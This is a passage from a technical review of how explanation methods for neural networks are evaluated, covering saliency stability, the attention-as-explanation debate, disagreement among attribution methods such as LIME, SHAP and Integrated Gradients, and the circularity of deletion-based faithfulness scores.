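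This test catches only random variation. Integrated Gradients involves no random sampling, so it would give the same scores every time even if they were wrong. For LIME, however, repeated runs provide a baseline that fragility studies need. If two runs on the unaltered review already disagree, some of the disagreement after a synonym swap may also be random.

The model can also be tested without an explainer. Tian and colleagues did this by covering either the object or its background and recording whether the label changed.

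### Stability as a property of the pair

In the July 2026 position paper *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting argue that calling a model's explanations stable makes no sense without naming the explanation method. They compared three networks that classify chest X-rays, measuring how much each network's saliency maps changed between an early and a late stage of training, rather than between an original and an altered image. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages, and produced the maps with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. The table gives the average IoU between the early and late maps, where higher means more stable.

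| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 was the most stable network according to LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 was according to Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 came last both times, so this isn't the complete reversal that Elangovan and Ting describe, but a developer choosing between the top two would still pick a different network depending on the explainer. Training had also changed the networks' weights, so a faithful map may have needed to change too, and the most stable network isn't necessarily the one with the most accurate explanations.

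Their finding bears on a conclusion Yuan and colleagues drew from the defect counts. The IoU values varied more with the network's design than with the training data, so the team advised developers to fix the design. But DeepLIFT passes its scores back through the network's layers, so the design affects the explainer as well as the model. Repeating the count with a different explainer would show whether the same designs still looked worst.

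Elangovan and Ting want researchers to test every claim about stability with at least two explainers that are based on different mathematics, or to limit the claim to the explainer they used. They also want regulators to require the makers of medical software to name the explainer. Both measures would make it harder to report only the more flattering result.

They go further and recommend DenseNet201 because its two scores are almost equal. But two explainers can give a network the same stability score while highlighting different parts of every X-ray, since each score compares an explainer only with itself. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ may also share errors, because both combine a network's feature maps with gradients.

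## Attention weights judged by their agreement with other explanations

Some researchers test an explanation method by checking whether it ranks an input's features in the same order as another method. The best-known case is attention weights, which many papers had displayed as explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against using the weights this way, partly because they agreed poorly with gradient-based and leave-one-out measures of feature importance.

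### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace mainly studied the BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and stores a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. An attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average. Jain and Wallace trained these networks on ten datasets to classify texts, answer questions, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

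For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. A τ of 0.4 means the two rankings order 70% of the pairs the same way. The table gives average values for some of the datasets. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging.

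| Texts | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out | Simple network: attention and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST), negative | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Newsgroup posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital summaries, diabetes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

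The average correlation for the BiLSTM's attention weights was at most 0.47 on every dataset. Gradients and leave-one-out usually correlated much better with each other than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace used this to answer the objection that unimportant words, whose relative ranking hardly matters, had lowered the correlations, because such noise should have affected every pair of methods.

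But gradients and leave-one-out are closely related. The gradient score is a straight-line estimate of what would happen if the numbers representing a word were set to zero, and leave-one-out measures what happens when the word is deleted, so we would expect them to agree even if neither explains the model well. An attention weight instead measures the share of a hidden state in an average. In a BiLSTM, the hidden state at "film" in "a sometimes tedious film" can also carry the information that the film is tedious. Attention could then fall on "film" while deleting "tedious" changes the prediction most, and both scores would be correct. Jain and Wallace suspect that this mixing of information across words causes the low correlations.

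They offer the simple network as further evidence against noise, since its correlations were much higher. Some of that agreement is built in, however. They held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, and each hidden state in the simple network depends on only one word. The gradient score of word t is therefore

gₜ = αₜ × (sensitivity of the output to word t's hidden state)

where αₜ is the attention weight. If two words have equally influential hidden states and one gets twice the attention, its gradient score is twice as high. This reference contains the quantity under test.

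Jain and Wallace say that they do not regard gradients as "ground truth", and that how strongly attention weights should correlate with them is subjective. They still think poor agreement with several measures should worry anyone who uses attention as an explanation.

### Replacing the attention weights

Their other argument is that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should lead to a different prediction. This is a metamorphic relation, and the tester can check it without a second explainer by changing the weights and keeping the rest of the network unchanged.

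Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had held most of the attention. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the output stayed at 0.01. The search succeeded for many texts in most datasets. The clearest exception was the hospital summaries of patients with diabetes, which usually contain a few decisive words.

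Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, called the correlation experiments "convincing" but objected to the experiments with replaced weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with a component that is trained together with the other layers. Jain and Wallace removed that component and searched for weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any trained network would produce them. The search also had a lot of freedom, since an average IMDb film review has 179 words, giving it 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve. Even if another set of weights would work as well, the original set may still be one valid explanation among several.

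Wiegreffe and Pinter propose first checking whether the network needs attention at all. They retrained it with equal weights for every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.942 to 0.934 for the newsgroup posts, so they dropped the newsgroup data from their later tests. Those posts had also produced the lowest correlations between attention and both gradients and leave-one-out, but these are weak evidence against attention as an explanation if the network barely depended on it.

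Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to copy the original network's predictions while using different attention weights. These networks were about as accurate as the original, and their attention differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Trained networks can therefore produce alternative weights themselves, although Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how far the weights could move without affecting the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this is a reason for caution when looking for a single faithful explanation in attention.

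Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation, and measured how well it classified texts using them.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
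| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, and the alternative ones did badly on all but anemia. The original attention weights therefore contained information about which words predict the label. This does not show that the original network based its predictions on those words. Words that people had marked as important might help the simpler network just as much, but that would not be evidence of how the original network worked.

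### Five more methods and a second kind of model

Other researchers adopted the correlation test when they introduced new ways of computing or training attention, and presented closer agreement with Integrated Gradients or with deletion scores as a sign of improvement. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and asked whether the reference methods agree with one another. They published a fuller version as *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022).

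They compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, and two approximations of SHAP: Grad-SHAP (computed from Integrated Gradients) and Deep-SHAP (computed from DeepLIFT). For a BiLSTM like the one Jain and Wallace had used, they took the raw attention weights. For DistilBERT, a transformer that applies attention in every layer, they used attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers into one score per word. Of the five datasets, two contain film reviews and three contain pairs of sentences or questions. They trained each model three times and explained 500 test examples each time.

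The table gives the range of the average τ across datasets.

| Methods compared | DistilBERT, all datasets | BiLSTM, film reviews | BiLSTM, text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and each of the other five | 0.05–0.27 | 0.11–0.25 | 0.01–0.32 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.003–0.15 | 0.47–0.59 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05–0.22 | 0.73–0.87 | 0.25–0.50 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04–0.18 | 0.70–0.81 | 0.22–0.40 |
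| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39–0.55 | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65–0.81 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45–0.60 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.58–0.62 |

On DistilBERT, τ exceeded 0.3 for only two pairs, each consisting of a method and the SHAP approximation computed from it. When Neely and colleagues left out those pairs, the attribution methods had an average τ of 0.11 with one another and 0.17 with attention. Low agreement with attribution methods had been used as evidence against attention, but those methods agreed slightly less with one another than with attention.

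The BiLSTM results look more like those of Jain and Wallace. Agreement averaged 0.43 among the attribution methods and 0.18 between them and attention. However, this BiLSTM hardly depended on its attention weights. Giving every word the same weight changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point on each dataset, whereas DistilBERT lost between 1 and 18 points.

The high agreement on film reviews may also reflect the model more than the quality of the methods. If a model adds up one score per word, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP and leave-one-out all give the same attribution, provided they use the same baseline. A small network that classifies reviews by their positive and negative words could come close to adding scores this way. The methods diverge when words interact, which is also when a user most needs to know which one to trust.

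Neely and colleagues also object to τ itself, because it counts every pair of words equally. In one review, almost every method highlighted the word "technically" and the heat maps looked alike, but the average τ was 0.01. Suppose two methods rank "tedious" first in "a sometimes tedious film" but put the other three words in opposite orders. The methods agree on three of the six pairs and disagree on the other three, so τ is 0, even though both identify the same word as most important.

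Comparing only the top words would avoid this problem, but the methods still disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found widespread disagreement on tabular, text and image data, and Neely and colleagues note that it persisted when the comparison covered only the top features. Of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their everyday work.

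The deeper objection to judging explanations by their agreement is that it assumes a single ideal ranking. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which should rank higher, and several rankings may be equally faithful. Neely and colleagues recommend that practitioners try several methods and have people judge which explanations fit their intuition for the task. That would replace an unvalidated reference with a measure of plausibility. Their earlier paper recommended a set of separate diagnostic tests instead.

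### When agreement is evidence

Psychologists faced this problem much earlier, because they can't observe a trait such as anxiety directly. They check one measure of the trait against another, and call agreement between the two convergent validity. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that such a check supports a measure's validity only if the two methods are as different as possible. Two questionnaires may agree because the same person answered both with the same habits. Agreement between a questionnaire and a stranger's observations is stronger evidence that both measure the trait.

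A calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose that a model uses half of its features, and that an explainer flags a used feature with probability 0.8 and an unused one with probability 0.3. If it flags a feature, the probability that the model uses that feature is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

Now suppose a second explainer, with the same error rates, flags the feature too. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to

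(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.88

If the two explainers always make the same errors, the second flag adds no information and the probability stays at 0.73. If the second explainer copies the first in half of cases and otherwise produces its result independently, the probability is 0.79.

The amount of agreement isn't enough to determine which of these cases applies. Explainers that always err together agree on every feature, while the independent ones agree on only 63% of features, and the correlation between their flags is just 0.25. Yet the independent pair provides stronger evidence when both flag a feature. Attention weights had correlations with other methods in a range that includes 0.25, and values this low are as compatible with two fairly accurate methods as with two poor ones.

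When only one of the independent explainers flags a feature, the probability is 0.43, close to the initial 0.5, so the user learns very little.

Campbell and Fiske also wanted psychologists to check that a measure does not correlate with measures of unrelated traits. Researchers could test explainers similarly by comparing two methods on a trained network and again on one with random weights. If the methods agree equally well on both networks, their agreement can't be evidence of what the trained network learned.

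### Agreement between relatives

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth*, made agreement one of four measures of quality, under the name "mutual verification". They scale two attribution maps a and b to the same length and average the distance between them over many images:

M = average of ‖ a/‖a‖ − b/‖b‖ ‖

A score of 0 means the maps are proportional, and lower scores count as more convincing. The best scores came from comparing LRP, gradient times input, and Deep-SHAP with one another.

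These methods are not independent of one another. Sarpong and Commey describe a proof that the version of LRP in this experiment gives the same result as gradient times input if the network has no biases and its units pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. Deep-SHAP, like LRP, passes scores backwards through the network by fixed rules. Much of the "verification" therefore comes from running nearly the same calculation more than once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree and all be unreliable, citing the weight tests by Adebayo and colleagues. They say the comparison still gives insight into how the methods are related.

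In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) make a more limited case for agreement. They argue that a pattern found by several methods is less likely to be an artefact of one technique, but warn that agreement does not make the model correct or fair. Their software shows attributions from LIME, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP side by side. TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values from the structure of decision trees, and KernelSHAP estimates them by sampling. The software also shows how many of the model's decision rules involve each range of a feature's values.

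Comparing explanation methods is a reasonable way to catch errors that only one method makes. If LIME draws an unlucky sample, TreeSHAP will not repeat the mistake. But LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model on artificial inputs, so both can be wrong if the model behaves oddly on such inputs.

The decision rules are a more independent source, and they sometimes contradicted the attributions. The team trained a random forest to identify bad credit risks among 1,000 loan applicants. For the feature recording a customer's other instalment plans, all three attribution methods agreed, but the rules suggested the opposite. The team advises caution about this feature. The two sources can differ without either being wrong, because the rule count includes rules from deep in a tree that apply to hardly any applicants, while SHAP measures how far a feature moves the prediction.

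Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, study models that detect disease from recordings of chickens. A steady background noise, such as a ventilation hum, can reveal the label, and they warn that models or explainers may agree on this noise and make it look like a robust finding. In one experiment, they added high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy birds, trained four networks of different designs, and explained all four with Integrated Gradients.

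To detect agreement on steady noise, they shifted the four maps in time by random amounts and measured the remaining overlap. Maps of a continuous noise overlap as much as before, while maps of a brief cough no longer line up. If all four maps mark the same tenth of a recording, shifting reduces their expected overlap to about a thousandth of the original. The test flagged 81 of 121 unhealthy recordings and 19 of 139 healthy ones as dominated by steady noise.

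Madabushi and colleagues thus tested agreement between models, using a single explainer. If the networks did use the added noise, a map that highlights it is faithful, and the fault lies with the networks. A separate problem arises when explainers agree on something the model doesn't use. Several saliency methods tend to highlight edges, for example, so their agreement on the outline of a bird may come from the picture rather than from the model. Shifting the maps wouldn't expose this, because an outline has a definite place in a picture, as a cough does in a recording.

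Developers can also control how much explainers disagree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explainers agree. Such training may produce a simpler model that is easier to explain. But once agreement is a training goal, finding it afterwards is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

### When disagreement is evidence

Sarpong and Commey hold that a disagreement between two attribution methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods use the same definition of absence, baseline, path from baseline to input, and kind of altered input. If these choices differ, the disagreement may reflect only that difference, as in the min(x₁, x₂) example.

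They recommend working through possible causes in order:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their baselines and their definitions of an absent feature.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method by running it again with more computation.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

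Campbell and Fiske required the two methods to be dissimilar but also to measure the same trait. For explainers, this means choosing two methods that calculate the same quantity in different ways. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are such a pair if the user gives them the same definition of an absent feature. In the credit data, TreeSHAP linked several middle and older age groups to lower risk, while KernelSHAP was close to neutral. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues suggest that the influence of age may be weak or sensitive to the choice of method. A user following the protocol would first check that the settings match and give KernelSHAP more samples, since the two methods should then converge on the same values.

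Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP show low agreement on DistilBERT. Both are meant to approximate Shapley values, so if their settings matched, at least one approximated them poorly. Comparing each with exact Shapley values on very short texts would show which.

Attention weights and leave-one-out scores fail the protocol at the second step, because attention has no baseline and no definition of an absent word. More computation would not make them agree. Their weak correlation is a good reason not to use an attention map to predict the effect of deleting a word, but it can't show whether the map is faithful to how the model combined its hidden states. Sarpong and Commey, writing seven years after Jain and Wallace, describe the debate as still unsettled and attention as at best a partial attribution.

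## Deletion scores that are themselves explanation methods

Jain and Wallace judged attention weights partly by their agreement with leave-one-out, which is another explainer. Many researchers try to avoid using a second explainer by removing the words or pixels that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output falls. Ju and colleagues argue that this perturbation score still compares one explainer with another, even though it is computed from the model's own output.

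### Scoring an explanation by removal

Suppose a classifier gives "a sometimes tedious film" a 0.95 probability of being negative, and an explanation ranks the words "tedious", "sometimes", "film", "a". A tester deletes the words in that order. The probabilities in the table are made up.

| Words deleted | Text left | Probability of "negative" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a sometimes tedious film | 0.95 | 0 |
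| 1 | a sometimes film | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | a film | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | a | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, define comprehensiveness as the average drop over all the steps. For a model f and a text x of L words:

comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top l words)], for l = 0 to L

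In the example, the score is (0 + 0.35 + 0.50 + 0.45 + 0.45) / 5 = 0.35. A higher score is better, because a good ranking puts the decisive words near the top, so they are removed early.

For sufficiency, the tester starts from an empty text, adds words from the top of the ranking, and averages the gaps between each output and the original one. A lower average is better. If "tedious" alone gets 0.90, "sometimes tedious" 0.85 and "sometimes tedious film" 0.95, the gaps, starting with the empty text, are 0.45, 0.05, 0.10, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.12.

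The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is an older name, from work on images, for roughly the same measure as comprehensiveness. Ju and colleagues use a simpler version that alters only the top k% of the words in each text and averages the drop in probability over many texts. In the example, deleting half of the words gives 0.50. They also plot the probability as more words are altered and measure the area under the curve (AUC), which should be small for a faithful ranking. With images, researchers usually call this area the deletion score. The insertion score is the area under the curve when the tester adds pixels to a blank picture.

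To compute deletion rank correlation, the tester removes one word at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and compares the order of the drops with the order of the explanation's scores. Suppose the drops are 0.35 for "tedious", 0.05 for "film", 0 for "a" and −0.02 for "sometimes", since the text sounds slightly more negative without the hedge. The explanation put "sometimes" second, so its rank correlation with the drops is only 0.4.

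### The argument that removal is an attribution method

Ju and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. A perturbation score assesses how important the top-ranked words are by altering them and measuring the change in the output.
2. A procedure that gives a set of words a number for its importance is already an attribution method, though for sets and not single words.
3. If the set contains one word and the tester deletes it, the number is that word's leave-one-out score. In the example, both are 0.35 for "tedious".
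4. The perturbation score therefore measures how similar an explanation is to another attribution method, and nobody has shown that this other method is faithful.

If they are right, an explainer should do best when the test alters words the same way the explainer does. They checked this on the film reviews of SST-2 with three explainers that alter words differently. Leave-one-out deletes the word. Marg replaces it with other words, weighting each by the probability that the language model BERT gives it in that position. HEDGE divides the text into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by replacing all the other words with meaningless padding tokens.

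| How the tester alters the text | Score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes top-ranked words | AOPC (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Deletes top-ranked words | AUC (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replaces top-ranked words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replaces top-ranked words | AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
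| Pads low-ranked words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
| Pads low-ranked words | AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Each explainer scored best when the test altered the input in much the same way the explainer does. The published evaluation of Marg had used replacement and that of HEDGE had used deletion, so readers could not compare the two methods from those papers.

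The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is the cleaner result because only the alteration changed, although Marg's lead on AOPC is just 0.013. The padding test used a different filler and also altered the words at the bottom of the ranking instead of the top, which makes it more like a sufficiency test. HEDGE's win therefore can't be attributed to the padding alone.

### Why the filler decides the winner

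In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical reason for such reversals. They prove that the best explainer for a linear model depends on how the tester removes features. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion score when the tester sets the features to zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get it when the tester adds random noise to them.

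The linear model 2x₁ + x₂, on which SHAP violated relation 1, shows why. With the input (0.1, 3), setting each feature to zero in turn ranks x₂ first, while adding the same amount to each in turn ranks x₁ first. The rankings differ because the first test measures how much each feature contributes to this output, while the second measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. Missing information about the model can't explain the conflict, since the two weights specify the model completely.

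Picard and colleagues computed deletion scores for more than 15 explainers applied to a deep image network, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the removed pixels with noise, a single colour, shuffled neighbouring pixels or other substitutes, and the ranking of the explainers depended on which substitute they used.

Picard and colleagues looked for a filler that removes the information in a region while keeping the picture similar to the training data. None of the usual fillers did both, and those that removed more information also made the picture less like the training data. With most fillers, the network still confidently named a class even when the filler covered the entire picture. The team generated a separate filler for each network, an image designed to leave that network's second-to-last layer at zero, and reports that it balances the two goals better.

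Insertion rankings were much more stable across fillers, but that doesn't necessarily make them better. Explainers got 80% of their insertion score while the picture was still far from anything in the training data. Rankings can agree across fillers because they all favour the explainer that makes the picture resemble the training data fastest.

### Searching for the best score

Leave-one-out scored best on both deletion tests on SST-2, but it is not always the best explainer when the tester deletes several words one after another. In the four-word example, it ranks the words in the order "tedious", "film", "a", "sometimes". If "a sometimes" and "sometimes" each get a probability of 0.55, this ranking has a comprehensiveness of 0.32, below the original explanation's 0.35. Leave-one-out deletes each word only while the rest of the sentence is present, so it does not measure the effect of deleting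 "sometimes" after "tedious" has been removed.

Zhou and Shah asked which explanation would be best for each score. They say that an explanation solves a score if no other explanation of the same input does better, and they prove that leave-one-out solves two of them. One is deletion rank correlation. Leave-one-out's scores are the very drops that the tester compares them with, so the correlation is always 1. The other records whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. Leave-one-out puts the word with the largest drop on top, and with two labels this word changes the prediction if any single word does. (With three or more labels the proof is looser, because a smaller drop can be enough if the lost probability all goes to one rival label.)

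Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on how an explanation ranks the words, so in principle a computer could find the best ranking for either score by trying them all. But the sentences in the experiment had 19 words on average, which gives about 10¹⁷ rankings, so Zhou and Shah used a beam search. It starts with each word in first place, extends each partial ranking with every possible next word, and keeps only the 100 best at each step until all the words are ranked. It can compare partial rankings because both scores are sums over the steps.

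They ran the search on a sentiment classifier for film reviews, aiming for the highest comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

| Explainer | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
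| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME took. A version that kept only one candidate at each step still reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds. Zhou and Shah conclude that anyone who accepts these scores as the measure of quality has no reason to use LIME or SHAP.

Leave-one-out came fifth, behind LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. This limits the argument by Ju and colleagues, because a score that removes many words is not equivalent to leave-one-out. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) similarly says that value zeroing, which measures how the prediction changes when a feature is set to zero, should in theory have the best possible deletion and insertion scores if the tester measures changes in probability. This is true of the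 first removal, but after that the best order depends on which features have already been removed.

The search also makes their argument more general. Even when a score doesn't match any common explainer, some explanation always scores best on it, and an explainer can return that one.

### Turning an explainer into a score

The reverse is also possible. Any explainer can serve as a score if the tester measures how close other explanations come to its own:

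score of explanation e = −(distance between e and the explainer's own explanation)

The explainer gets 0, the best possible score, and every other explainer scores below 0. Zhou and Shah call this two-way correspondence the duality of definitions and evaluations. Researchers treat the gradient as a definition of importance and comprehensiveness as an evaluation largely out of habit, and the idea behind leave-one-out is already used as both.

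Nobody publishes a score that measures distance from LIME because, as Zhou and Shah explain, using one would amount to claiming that LIME is the best explainer, by a "seemingly unjustifiable circular logic". By their own duality, comprehensiveness has the same problem, since it ranks explanations by how closely they match what the beam search is designed to find. It seems less circular mainly because people knew about the score before the explainer.

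Zhou and Shah nevertheless recommend the beam-search explainer. They suggest studying each notion of importance on its merits, whether it is used to explain or to evaluate, and judging explanations by whether they help people with practical tasks such as finding a model's errors. But usefulness is a different standard from faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg showed with the example of the highlighted punctuation.

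### Whether the optimised explanations cheat

A search that optimises a score directly might exploit quirks in the score's formula and find rankings that do badly by any other standard. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Zhou and Shah checked for this using four scores that the search had not optimised.

The beam-search explanations came first on one score: deleting words in their order changed the label after 25.2% of the words on average, compared with 28.1% for LIME. Deleting only the top word changed the label in 25.0% of texts, close to the 26.4% for leave-one-out. On deletion rank correlation they reached 0.438, behind LIME at 0.527. Random explanations came first on the last score, which measures whether the probability rises steadily as the tester adds words, starting with the lowest-ranked. Zhou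 and Shah attribute this to a flaw in the score. Words that count against the prediction belong at the bottom of the ranking, so with a correct ranking the probability first falls and then rises.

They also shuffled the rankings slightly to see whether the high scores depended on a few unusual combinations of words. The beam-search scores fell somewhat faster than those of other explainers on two measures but stayed the highest. The beam-search explainer was also competitive in tests with planted words.

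This is good evidence that the search did not just exploit one formula. But apart from the planted words, all of these tests change the text, either according to the ranking or one word at a time, and measure how the output changes. If removing words is a poor way to find out what a model relies on, all of these scores share that fault, and good results on several of them can't reveal it.

### If faithfulness means response to removal

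A perturbation score has an advantage over a comparison between explainers such as attention and gradients. When a tester deletes "tedious" and the probability falls to 0.60, that drop is a fact about the classifier and doesn't depend on the choice of explainer. One could therefore answer Ju and colleagues by defining a faithful explanation as one that correctly predicts how the output responds when features are missing. Under that definition, the score measures what it should, and LIME's score of 0.649 measures how well LIME approximates a known quantity.

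This removes the circularity, but the definition is incomplete until it names the features that are removed together and what replaces them, and those choices decided which explainer won on SST-2. "Marg is the most faithful" would have to become "Marg best identifies the words whose replacement changes the output". There is also little reason to compare explainers on the score, because the one that solves for it is right by definition. Other explainers might still be faster or provide more information. For example, the beam search returns only a ranking, while LIME and SHAP also indicate how much more one word matters than another.

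Most users of an explanation want to know what the model relied on when it processed the intact text. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful". Deleting any one of the three adjectives may change nothing because the other two remain, so leave-one-out would rate all three as unimportant. Scores that remove several words handle such cases better. But even if removing certain words changes the output, it takes a further argument to show that the model used those words in a particular way. If the only evidence for that is a high perturbation score, the charge of circularity still applies.

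In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) show how badly that step can fail. For each image, they optimised a nested series of masks to keep the network's output for the predicted class as high as possible throughout the insertion test. The resulting maps were fragmented and noisy, yet they achieved an insertion score of 0.849 for ResNet50 on ImageNet, compared with 0.566 for the best existing explainer tested.

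Zhang and McMillan then tested whether the network was still recognising the picture in the same way. In one of its last layers, they switched off the channels that had supported the original prediction, choosing them one at a time until the probability of the class had halved. With those channels off, the existing explainers kept between 36% and 46% of their insertion scores, while the optimised masks kept about 80%. The network had evidently reached the right class by a different route when given the partly covered pictures, which they call pathway rerouting. Its output on these altered pictures was real behaviour, but a poor guide to what it had done with the original.

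Switching off channels is itself a removal test inside the network, and Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that it can create unnatural internal states. A version for a vision transformer, which removed image patches, did not separate the optimised masks (45%) from two ordinary explainers (46% and 47%). The evidence is strongest for convolutional networks, where the clear outlier was an explainer that had optimised the score without restriction. Zhou and Shah's search had much less room to exploit the score in this way because it could only order whole words, whereas the masks could fade each pixel separately.

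The model can also distort deletion scores. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) sharply raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by changing how a model treats incomplete texts, without changing its predictions or explanations for normal texts.

### Relation 1 as a deletion score

Relation 1 in the SHAP and LIME study requires that a feature with a larger attribution moves the prediction more. For its graded version, Spieker and colleagues compute the rank correlation ρ between the attributions and the changes in the output. Set beside deletion rank correlation, it looks very familiar:

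deletion rank correlation = ρ(aᵢ, f(x) − f(x without feature i))

relation 1 = ρ(|aᵢ|, |f(x with δ added to feature i) − f(x)|)

The tester shifts the feature by δ instead of deleting it, and ignores the signs. Otherwise the two are the same, so Zhou and Shah's proof also applies here. The explainer that reports the size of each shift's effect always has a rank correlation of 1, unless the effects are all equal. The correlations for SHAP and LIME therefore measure how closely each resembles this "shift-one-out" explainer. For a linear model, this explainer ranks features by the size of their gradients, which matches what Picard and colleagues proved for added noise.

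Random attributions had a correlation of about zero, which Spieker and colleagues take as confirmation that the violations are not artefacts of the measure's design. This control shows that SHAP and LIME contain information about the effect of a shift. But it would give the same result if the shift were the wrong standard, because almost any attribution that depends on the model will predict the model's behaviour better than random numbers do.

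They also report AOPC scores between 0.73 and 0.88 for SHAP on the housing models, and interpret them as confirming that the explanations are faithful to each model. AOPC removes features cumulatively, while relation 1 shifts them one at a time, so the AOPC result adds some information. But both test how the output responds to altered features, so AOPC can't show whether that response is the right reference for judging explanations.

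A metamorphic test can thus be as circular as any other test. The shift test by Kindermans and colleagues avoided circularity because it assumed nothing about which pixels were important. Relation 1, however, relies on a definition of importance, so explainers that use the same definition will satisfy it.

### Explainers trained on the scores

Developers have since built explainers by optimising the scores directly, as Zhou and Shah suggested. Most of the recent ones use a second network, trained to produce an explanation in a single step instead of searching afresh for each input.

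Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, trained such a network to imitate the explanations of existing methods, after discarding any that fell below a threshold on one of ten perturbation scores. At the same time, they trained it to make the attributions of a removed set of features add up to a number that tracks the effect of removing them. They then compared the network with the existing methods by average rank on the same ten scores. It came first or joint first on all twelve image, text and table tasks. On the two tasks with news articles, it tied with occlusion, which removed one token at a time and so amounted to leave-one-out.

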